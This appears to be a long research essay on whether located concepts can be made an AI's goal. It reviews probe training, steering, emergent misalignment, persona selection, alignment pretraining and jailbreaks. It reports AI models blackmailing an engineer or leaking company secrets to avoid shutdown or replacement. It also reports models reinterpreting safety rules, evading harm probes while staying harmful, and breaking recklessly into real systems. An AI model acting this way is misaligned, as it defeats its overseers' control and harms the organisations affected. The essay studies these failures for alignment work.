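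So developers probably need both kinds of test. They can use cases that separate the candidates to find out what a feature tracks, then change the activations to see whether the model acts on it. The first kind is useful even when people disagree about the right answer. Thoughtful people would disagree about whether the staff should help the man in the care home to stop his treatment, but if a model always sides with the hero of the film, its developers have learned which of the two concepts it is following.

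## Can a located concept be made the goal of a system?

Suppose the care home's developers have found the feature that represents what is good for a resident, and have ruled out its near-copies through testing. The model might still use this feature only to answer questions about welfare, while something else determines what it writes in its reports. To make such a feature guide the system's behaviour, researchers have proposed connecting it to the system's planner, attaching a positive value to it, pushing the model's activations towards it, or using it as the reward in training.

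### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth makes two assumptions. The first is that an AI has an internal concept for a suitable target, such as human values or what the user intends. The second is that training has produced a general-purpose search, a part of the system that can take almost any goal and look for a way to achieve it. With good enough tools for examining the network, researchers could then:

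1. find the concept;
2. find the search process;
3. rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal.

People seem to have a search of this kind. Wentworth mentions a colleague who, over a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. The colleague used the same general ability for each task and only the goal changed, whereas retargeting would fix the goal permanently.

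Alignment researchers distinguish between choosing a good target (outer alignment) and getting the system to pursue it (inner alignment). Retargeting would solve inner alignment by setting the goal directly, but developers would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" is easier to express in an AI's concepts than "human values". He also expects that developers would have to build the target from several internal concepts and repeat the retargeting throughout training, so that the system never becomes capable while it has a bad goal. He doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

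Several commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted that trained systems contain a search anyone could retarget. One cited Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialized knowledge about which positions win. If its goal were changed to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but most of that knowledge would be useless. Another pointed out that a network limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, and then most of the intelligence is in whatever generated those ten, which retargeting the search wouldn't change.

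Wentworth replied that some shortcuts don't depend on the goal. For example, the straight-line distance to a destination in a maze, ignoring walls, is a useful guide wherever the destination is. The second commenter accepted that a system could work this way but expected real ones to be more specialized. If so, developers might find the concept but have nothing in the system to connect it to.

### Attaching value to a concept

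Byrnes expects future AI to learn much as a brain does, with one part that produces thoughts and another that assigns each thought a value. Such a system would have a built-in place for a goal. In *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023), he compares installing a goal there to making a person love the moon. Someone you greatly admire convinces you that the moon is wonderful. You start collecting moon-themed cards, volunteer for a lunar mission, and would oppose anyone who planned to blow the moon up.

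This works, on Byrnes's account, because the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts:

V(thought) = w₁V(part 1) + w₂V(part 2) + …

Raising the value of "the moon" therefore makes a poster or a trip more attractive if it involves the moon.

To apply this to an AI, developers would let it learn until it understood language and had a concept of human flourishing. They would look for the activations that occur when, for example, a character in a video says "human flourishing", and check that these represent the concept and not just someone saying the words. Then they would set the concept's value very high and let all other values fade. Useful habits, such as keeping a to-do list, would regain some value by contributing to human flourishing. They would have to make this change after the AI learned the concept but before it could resist.

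Byrnes chose flourishing over "I am being helpful" partly because developers can't easily find the activations for the latter. They would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, but an AI that was only pretending would act the same way.

He says he doesn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future. The AI might come to care more about its useful habits than about flourishing. It might also object to people changing themselves so much that they no longer matched its idea of a human.

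### Steering towards a value

Today's language models have no separate table of values to edit, but developers can steer them. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ConVA, which steers a model towards one of Schwartz's ten basic values.

They first had to separate each value from features that correlate with it. When they asked GPT-4o for texts about "security", the texts often mentioned money and digital technology, so the resulting direction would have partly represented "digital". They therefore had GPT-4o write each text in two versions, with the same situation but opposite values. They found that 100 pairs per value were enough.

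A classifier trained on these pairs gives each activation e a probability of expressing the value:

P(e) = sigmoid(w·e + b)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, and w points in the direction of the value. To reach a chosen probability P₀, ConVA moves the activation in that direction by

ε = (sigmoid⁻¹(P₀) − w·e − b) / |w|

For example, a score of −1 corresponds to a probability of 27%, and 90% requires a score of about 2.2, so the score has to rise by 3.2. If w has length 2, the activation has to move by 3.2 / 2 = 1.6. ConVA makes no change if the probability is already high enough. A separate classifier, called the gate, switches the steering off for prompts unrelated to the value.

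Three people judged that a Llama 2 model steered with ConVA put the intended value first in 79% to 87% of its answers, compared with 30% to 43% when a prompt alone told the model to hold that value. ConVA worked even when the prompt told the model to violate the value. The model's average score on four subjects from a multiple-choice exam fell from 47.6% to 45.5% with the gate and to 27.2% without it, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

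In one example, a user asks whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more personal ones, and the model steered towards tradition warmly recommends the traditional ones. Steering changes the model's advice here, but a goal would also have to guide long series of actions, which Jin and colleagues didn't test. The value also has no effect when the gate fails to detect that it is relevant. For instance, the gate may not classify a request to summarize a resident's week as a question about honesty.

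Developers can also use a direction v to remove a concept, by subtracting the part of each activation h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Here v has length 1. In concept ablation fine-tuning, a technique from 2025, developers do this while they train the model, so it has to learn the task without using the concept. If the care home's old reports flatter the management, blocking a direction for flattery might let a model learn the reports' format without learning to flatter. This could prevent a bad goal from forming, but it wouldn't install a good one. The model might also learn the same flattery through a correlated feature.

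Removing a direction from a finished model can drastically change its behavior. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that removing the refusal directions from a Llama 3 model raised its average harmfulness on dangerous requests from 0.09 to 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Rewards from a model's own features

Steering has to continue for as long as the model runs, whereas training on a feature could change the model itself. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used such training to reduce the number of false claims a Gemma 3 model makes in long answers.

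They first had a stronger model with web search check and label the claims in many of Gemma's answers. They used these labels to train probes on Gemma's activations to detect claims that were probably false. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes estimated whether the retraction or correction was good, and the reward was this estimate multiplied by scores for being readable and on topic. The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations.

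The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of this came from the machinery around the model:

| Source of the reduction | Share of the original false claims |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unprompted | 10% |
| Corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of it more careful | 35% |
| Retractions and corrections resolve false claims | 13% |

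Only the 10% is evidence that training made the model itself more accurate when nothing prompted it to check. Training did little harm to Gemma's other abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other tests changed by at most one point. It made almost as many claims as before, about 63 per answer, so the improvement didn't come simply from making fewer claims. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using the stronger model as the judge would have cost about $344,000.

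### When an optimizer meets a detector

A search for whatever activates a feature most strongly may find something other than what the feature normally detects. An honesty feature, for instance, might respond to a frank tone as well as to honest reports, so training a system to activate it strongly could produce frank-sounding lies.

A small calculation shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose one unit-length direction in a model's activations, u, carries dishonesty, while an unrelated direction, n, happens to accompany it in the probe's training data. The probe measures

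score = 0.8u + 0.6n

where u and n are the amounts of each in the activation. Training has to lower the score by 1 with as little disruption as possible. If both directions are equally easy to change, the best solution lowers u by 0.8 and n by 0.6, so most of the effort goes into reducing dishonesty. But much of the model's behaviour may depend on u. If changing it is nine times as disruptive, with disruption measured by the squared size of the change, the best solution lowers u by only 0.21 and n by 1.39. The probe reports the same improvement, though the dishonesty has hardly changed.

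*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes an experiment in which researchers trained two models to avoid activations that probes classified as harmful. One was a Llama 3 model without its refusal directions, and the other was a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. When the probes stayed fixed, the models' activations crossed the probes' boundaries and the training loss fell to zero, which means the probes no longer detected any harm. But the models continued to behave harmfully, and their harmfulness scores stayed above 0.40.

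The researchers then updated the probes after every change to the model, using its current activations on the same 1,500 labelled texts. In the calculation above, an updated probe would rely less on n once n no longer accompanied dishonesty. With the updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment on honesty, a Qwen model under pressure to lie stuck to its stated beliefs 47% of the time before training, 63% after training with one linear probe, and 75% after training with a set of 16. When asked for an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model wrote one, while a trained model objected that the animal was real.

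The models trained on harmfulness behaved more strangely. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The trained models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and many of their responses were broken text, particularly those from the Mistral model. The probes indicated what to avoid but not what a good answer would be. The researchers had selected versions that kept at least 95% of the original performance on three standard tests, which evidently didn't detect these problems.

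Here, new probes trained on the finished models detected harmfulness and dishonesty almost as well as before, although critics fear that such training will also teach models to evade the probes that developers use to monitor them. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of using a probe to train a small Gemma model. In the first, a probe picked the least and most toxic of five replies, and the model learned to prefer the less toxic one. Its rate of toxic replies fell from 23% to about 14%, and the probe remained accurate. In the second, the model trained directly on toxic comments with a penalty from the probe. The resulting toxicity was 35%, only slightly below the 38% without the penalty, and the probe became somewhat less accurate, which suggests partial evasion. They ran each experiment only once, so these differences are uncertain.

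They speculate that a direct penalty lets the model evade the features the probe relies on, while learning to prefer some replies over others encourages it to keep those features, because they help tell the replies apart. Gentle selection may be fairly safe. When Prasad and colleagues used their probes to pick the best of up to 256 attempts at a correction, the success rate kept rising with the number of attempts. But a capable planner could consider far stranger possibilities than 256 ordinary replies.

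### Does an agent have to fool itself?

Turner argues that the danger depends on what the agent wants. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he considers an agent that cares only about how many diamonds a very smart person thinks its plan will produce. The agent will look for plans that make the person overestimate the number, so the person's judgment has to withstand every possible trick. Turner thinks making any evaluation this robust is extremely hard but unnecessary, because developers don't have to build agents that want high evaluations.

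An agent that wants diamonds uses its concept of a diamond to think of plans and choose between them. A plan to confuse that concept wouldn't produce diamonds, so the agent has no reason to adopt it. Byrnes makes a similar point with his example of a person who loves the moon. That person wouldn't arrange to believe that the moon is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because they would judge the plan by their present values, and it does nothing for the moon.

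Turner's distinction is sound, but an agent can still distort its own concepts. Critics have imagined a diamond-making AI that finds a cheaper process which leaves impurities in the stones, and has to decide whether they still count as diamonds. If it makes thousands of such decisions and always prefers the cheapest thing it can call a diamond, it may end up with something its designers wouldn't recognize as a diamond, even though it never tried to fool itself. It could also have acquired the wrong value to begin with, such as a liking for pictures of diamonds, and pursue that sincerely.

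The reply also applies less well to training. In the Llama experiment, training changed whatever lowered the loss, and the easiest change happened to leave the behaviour intact. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model was trying to fool the probes. An agent that cares about honesty might protect its own concept of it, but developers first have to produce that agent, using a process that selects for low loss rather than honesty.

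Whether retargeting works depends largely on how the concept is connected to the planner. Turner warns against searching for plans that maximize a feature's activation. Byrnes's plan partly runs the same risk, because his AI would judge thoughts by how strongly they activate its concept of flourishing. The pointers problem remains inside the AI, since nobody has yet shown how to connect a planner to what a concept refers to rather than to the concept's activation.

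### A fixed goal in a mind that learns

Even a feature that accurately represents a concept may stop doing so as the system learns. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes describes two kinds of learning in a brain-like AI. One changes its beliefs, as when you learn that the capital of Uganda is Kampala and your desires stay the same. The other, which Byrnes calls sculpting, changes its desires, as when you try a new activity, enjoy it and want to do it again.

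Too much sculpting makes the AI's desires match its reward, including the reward's mistakes. If people's approval is part of the reward, the AI may learn to want approval by any means, including threats. Wentworth's proposal and Byrnes's own 2023 plan both address this by stopping or limiting the sculpting once the AI has good desires. But the AI has to keep learning about the world to be useful, and what it learns can change the concept its goal depends on.

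Byrnes gives the example of talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which fits some of what we associate with helpfulness and conflicts with the rest. A person in doubt would think it over and keep consulting their social instincts. An AI without such instincts might decide more or less at random, or reject every option and do nothing. It might also replace the confused concept with new ones that have no value attached, and become indifferent.

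Byrnes thinks we tend to underestimate this problem because "human flourishing" is largely another way of saying "good". When you ask whether some bizarre future would count as flourishing, you are mostly asking whether you approve of it. The concept seems to extend to any case because you judge each case with your whole capacity for moral reasoning, which an AI that had learned only the concept wouldn't have.

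A commenter replied that models like Claude Opus already reason carefully about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions they got from somewhere. The commenter also thought that much of human morality comes from culture rather than instinct, since hardly anyone before the eighteenth century had the feelings of a modern utilitarian. Byrnes anticipates part of this in his essay, arguing that models handle strange scenarios well because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, but that the future may be as strange to them as our world would be to an ancient Egyptian. This is hard to test on current models, because people can only write scenarios that someone has imagined.

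Developers could also try to let an AI's desires change only in some situations. Byrnes suggests that people's compassion works this way. We learn it around people who are physically present, and it still guides us when they are absent, but we don't unlearn it then. This would explain why most of us don't gradually learn to exploit absent friends, even if we would get away with it. Byrnes has no worked-out plan for doing this in an AI, and since 2023 he has become more pessimistic about installing a concept by hand.

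Probes provide a small-scale version of the problem, and the results vary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests can still work after a substantial change of model. But in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A simple translation between the old and new activations restored them in all nine cases tested, without new labels. The translation recovers what the model still represents, but it doesn't show whether the model still represents the right concept.

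A model can also keep representing a concept while the concept's influence changes. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how six families of language models represent who wrote a text. After post-training, probes on the text itself worked about as well as before where the researchers could test them. But in four of the families, the information became harder to read at the point where the model forms its answer. If a feature for residents' welfare changed in this way, a probe could still find it even as it had less and less effect on the reports.

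Updating the probes throughout training avoids some of this drift, but the updates need labels. In the experiments on harmfulness and honesty, labelled texts kept the probes tracking the intended concept as the models changed. The probes would have tracked any mistakes in the labels just as closely, and the texts could cover only situations that someone had already judged.

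## Which concepts does fine-tuning select in practice?

Language model developers fine-tune a network on examples and scores. They don't yet find a concept in the network and connect it to a planner. Fine-tuning leads the network to act on whichever concept fits the examples and scores and is easiest for training to reach. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth argued that this could be a concept the network had already formed in pretraining. Experiments since 2025 suggest that it often is, though it isn't always the one the developers wanted.

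### Bad code and bad characters

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes two of the controls, in which neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code presented as educational had this effect. In the second control, the model still learned to write flawed code, but the code no longer implied anything bad about its writer.

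In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the bad examples weren't simply erasing that training.

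How often a model misbehaves depends on the model and the data. Mild misalignment appeared only once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, whereas with code the threshold was three quarters. Wang and colleagues also cite Edward Turner and colleagues, who found that a fairly small model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost perfectly coherent.

Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model copies complete answers, which might carry traces of a bad attitude, but in reinforcement learning it gets only a score for each answer. That is far too little information to describe a malicious personality from scratch. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may instead draw on something the model already represents.

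To look for it, they trained a sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, which split the model's activations into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad examples, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. In the pretraining data, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

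In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. By steering with single features, they raised the misalignment of aligned models to as much as 62% and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

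This search was biased towards Wentworth's mechanism, because an autoencoder trained on pretraining data was unlikely to find a concept that fine-tuning had created. Also, no single feature reproduced the full pattern of a misaligned model's behaviour. But the steering results are hard to dismiss, because a feature learned from ordinary text was enough to make an unmodified model malicious. The change was also easy to reverse, since about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. This makes more sense if training switched between characters the model already had than if it created a new one and then removed it.

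Wentworth seems to have been right that further training can select a concept the model learned in pretraining. But training selects a concept that fits the examples, whether or not the concept is good, so examples of bad behaviour can select the concept of a villain.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, turn this into a general account of AI assistants, in which fine-tuning takes one of the personas from pretraining and refines it into a character called the Assistant. To predict what a training example will teach, they ask what sort of character would give its reply to its request, because training makes the Assistant more like that character. For example, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, presumably because people who used those names lived in the nineteenth century.

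In its simplest form, this is ordinary updating on evidence. Suppose a model starts out 98.9% confident that the Assistant is competent and honest, with a 1% chance that it is careless and a 0.1% chance that it is malicious. Suppose also that these characters would slip a serious flaw into a program 1%, 20% and 80% of the time. Each flawed example then shifts the probabilities:

| Flawed examples | Competent and honest | Careless | Malicious |
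|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 2 | 9% | 35% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 13% | 86% |

The numbers are invented, and real training takes far more examples, but the table shows how a few thousand flawed programs could change a model's answers about money or politics. It also helps explain a remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers keep the flawed code but change the request so that the user explicitly asks for the flaw. All three characters would then write the flaw about equally often, so the example is no longer evidence about which one the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

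A fourth character also fits the examples: a good assistant whose one quirk is writing insecure code. If this character would write the flaws as reliably as a malicious one, no number of flawed programs could distinguish them, and the outcome would depend on which was more prominent after pretraining. That is probably the malicious one, since human writing has many villains and very few good people with a quirk like this. For the same reason, a care home that fine-tuned a model on old reports that omitted residents' falls might get a generally dishonest assistant instead of an honest one with an odd reporting style.

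Marks and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence that the Assistant comes from pretraining. One group found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters, and the same direction exists before fine-tuning, where it represents helpful, professional people. Another study found that under 1% of features were new after fine-tuning. When Anthropic's researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips. Its fine-tuning is unlikely to have rewarded that answer, but paperclips are a standard example in writing about AI takeover.

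If this account is right, fine-tuning selects a character rather than the goal "what is good for people", and that character has many values that no training example mentioned. This would explain why training on one value so often shifts others. It also suggests that developers are mostly getting the last of the five candidates in the care home case, which is what a decent character in a story would do. That is a much better target than the raters' approval, but it is still a different concept from the man's welfare.

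The Assistant may not explain everything an AI system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In between, training might create a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose developers train a model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 when asked about those Olympics. In the second case, no character would be lying, but the system would still deceive people, and a researcher who checked the Assistant's honesty would miss the deception.

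Marks and colleagues tested one prediction of the operating-system view by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin toss, where heads meant a task the model likes and tails meant one it strongly dislikes. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the pretrained version typically gave both about the same probability. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text written as the user, which counts against the strictest view that a fine-tuned model only predicts. Marks and colleagues remain unsure how complete their account is, and think it could become less accurate as companies do more reinforcement learning.

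### Better stories about AI

If models learn an AI's character from what people write about AI, developers could try to improve that writing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AIs behave either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

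The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI a good action and a tempting bad one, such as making its successor loyal to itself. The researchers wrote the synthetic documents around the scenarios in one set of questions, which came from articles, but kept a second set from textbooks separate. The table gives the percentage of bad choices before fine-tuning:

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
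|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues asked each question with the two answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%. The results of 45% and 51% are therefore close to no preference and are weak evidence that gloomy writing about AI makes models malicious. The fall to 9% is much clearer, and it carried over to the textbook questions. After both models were fine-tuned identically and instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. But the documents did not protect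 the model against emergent misalignment, and average scores on tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

OpenAI then tried the documents on a more capable model, similar to o4-mini, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. At this stage, one copy of the pretrained model read 230,000 of the good documents, a second read 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third read neither. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

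On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most tests with ordinary conversations, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the one that had read neither. On tests where the model acted by itself, such as those where it could cheat on impossible coding problems, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about bad AIs behaved better than the one that had read about good ones.

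OpenAI suggests, among other explanations, that either kind of document makes the subject of alignment more prominent in the model, so later training can use it more easily. That would fit a network that learns the relevant concepts from both sets of documents but doesn't learn from either set which concepts to act on. OpenAI also points out that 340 million tokens (short pieces of text) may have been too few.

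### Examples with reasons

A model spec is a company's written description of how its models should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first train a model on documents that discuss a spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tune the model on conversations that follow the spec.

In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of a Llama model on identical conversations in which the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just taste in cheese. Before this fine-tuning, they had trained one copy on documents explaining the preferences by affordability and the other on documents explaining them by love of America. Afterwards, the first copy also preferred more affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American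 positions on politics. Training on either set of documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect.

The two values are correlated features, and an explanation in words favoured one of them without any examples where the two conflict. This is probably the most encouraging result here for the pointers problem, though a model could have two different concepts that both fit the explanation.

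Li and colleagues then gave models the role of an email agent that discovers its company may replace it. The rate of misaligned choices, such as leaking company secrets to avoid being replaced, fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. The advantage of using the documents shrank with more data, and in the second model it disappeared.

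They also compared a bare list of rules with one that explained the values behind each rule. Some models trained on the bare list reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harmful actions. In one model, adding explanations cut the rate of such reinterpretation from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it to 12%.

These results may help explain why OpenAI's experiment found so little effect. Li and colleagues got large effects only when they combined documents with examples of good behaviour, and OpenAI deliberately left out the examples. If the documents mainly affect how a model interprets examples, they may have little effect without them.

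Anthropic has tried similar methods on Claude. In tests using fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this largely to safety training that had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. When the model had to act by itself in an unfamiliar situation, it reverted to patterns from pretraining and continued the scenario like a dramatic story about an AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

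Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well lowered Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues then matched this result with about a twenty-eighth as much data, 3 million tokens of quite different material in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. The quality of the advice was crucial, as the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution.

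The first remedy also shows that a good test score can be misleading. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which lacked that training. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned something closer to "don't do this in stories of this kind" than to the underlying principle.

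In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the constitutional documents survived further reinforcement learning. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a detailed, named concept of a character's values without fully connecting it to its own behaviour.

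Reinforcement learning can also strengthen good traits directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of other tests. The Decoder reports that results on health tests improved even when training left out all the health and science scenarios, and that later harmful fine-tuning had less effect than usual. This looks like the reverse of emergent misalignment, with narrow training selecting something broadly good.

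### Characters nobody has written

Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument but says it will still fail for superintelligence. Bostock imagines a robot that wants to make coffee when a baby is in the way. A friendly Claude either won't think of kicking the baby aside or will reject the idea, because the character it is playing affects both which options it considers and which one it chooses. But pretraining text has no real examples of a kind superintelligence. Such a system would face choices involving things that no human has a concept for, and it couldn't learn from the text what a decent character would do about them.

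Training would have to fill the gap. People develop their values through a mixture of feelings, experience and reflection, while a model would be rewarded for solving programming and maths problems. Bostock sees no reason for these processes to produce the same values, and doubts that there is a simple natural abstraction of the good that could guide both.

One reader replied that humans who made themselves vastly more intelligent would have no example to follow either, so the comparison should be with a specific method of enhancing humans, not an ideal one. Another thought that a model's motives would mostly persist as it grew more capable. On this view, the danger is a character that pretends to be good until it has enough power to stop. A third suggestion was to aim for trustworthy AI safety researchers at about human level, who could then work on the harder problem.

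The last reply seems the strongest, because it keeps the character close to people the text describes. The midtraining experiments give some support to both sides. The influence of OpenAI's documents did not carry over even from multiple-choice questions to ordinary agent tasks, a much smaller step than the one to superintelligence. But training Claude on advice about users' dilemmas changed how it acted in dilemmas of its own.

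### Tricks that work

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (February 2026) argues that jailbreaks of current language models are evidence that the models are pursuing something other than the values they display. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The essay is a response to optimists, who often argue that language models already reason well about morality and that human values are natural abstractions.

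Some readers answered that jailbreaks show only that alignment is imperfect, and that it makes more sense to ask whether a character is aligned than whether the whole network is. Andreoletti defends the argument by separating the claim that developers can easily train an aligned character from the claim that they can easily make it dominant, even when someone tries to bring out a different one. Andreoletti considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the second claim and weaker evidence against the first.

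In one kind of jailbreak, a computer search finds a string of near-gibberish that makes a model comply. Marks and colleagues doubt that the model predicts the Assistant would be persuaded by gibberish. They think the string more likely exploits a fault in the network and forces the reply to begin with something like "Sure", after which compliance is the most natural continuation. They compare this to getting a novelist drunk so that a character behaves differently. Other jailbreaks work by inviting the model to play someone else, and the toxic persona feature is strongly active on these.

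If these explanations are right, jailbreaks don't show that the Assistant secretly has bad values, just as a person who does something terrible after being drugged or deceived may have had good values all along. But developers who want a concept to be a system's goal need it to keep guiding the system's behavior, and it won't if a short piece of text can switch the system to a different character. The training by Jagadeesh and colleagues reduced the effect of such attacks, so developers can at least change how easily a character is displaced.

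### Evidence from real incidents

The evidence discussed so far comes from experiments, but in 2026 Anthropic's models also did real damage by accident. TechSpot reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, in six runs, in which Claude reached the internet and broke into real organizations' systems. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. The models were instructed to attack targets in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

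In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which judges the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The three incidents in the July review involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research system. Anthropic had been using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on its released models since Opus 4.5.

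The incidents don't look like emergent misalignment, because a villain wouldn't behave this way. They are harder to interpret than the experiments because the models had false instructions. In a simulation, the task requires breaking into the target, the testers want it, and a decent security expert would do it. These concepts lead to different actions only as evidence accumulates that the target is real. A careful expert would then stop and check, while a system whose main goal was to complete the task would have a reason to keep believing the instructions.

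The models' persistence fits the second description better, but a model that has seen many artificial tests could also have mistaken the real target for another test. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the task with varying amounts of evidence that the target is real, and including runs in which the model states that it is. If the model continued after that, a mistaken belief could no longer explain its behaviour. Six runs out of 141,006 don't give a useful rate, since a run with no route to a real system doesn't show what the model would have done with one.

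Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, to independently investigate the incidents. The agreement gives METR access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Those transcripts could help show whether the models were also reckless in runs where nothing went wrong.

A record without serious harm wouldn't show whether a model pursues people's welfare or a close substitute, because a model unable to cause a catastrophe could have a clean record either way. As models become more capable, developers will be less able to rely on limits on what models can do, and they will need evidence about which concept a model pursues.
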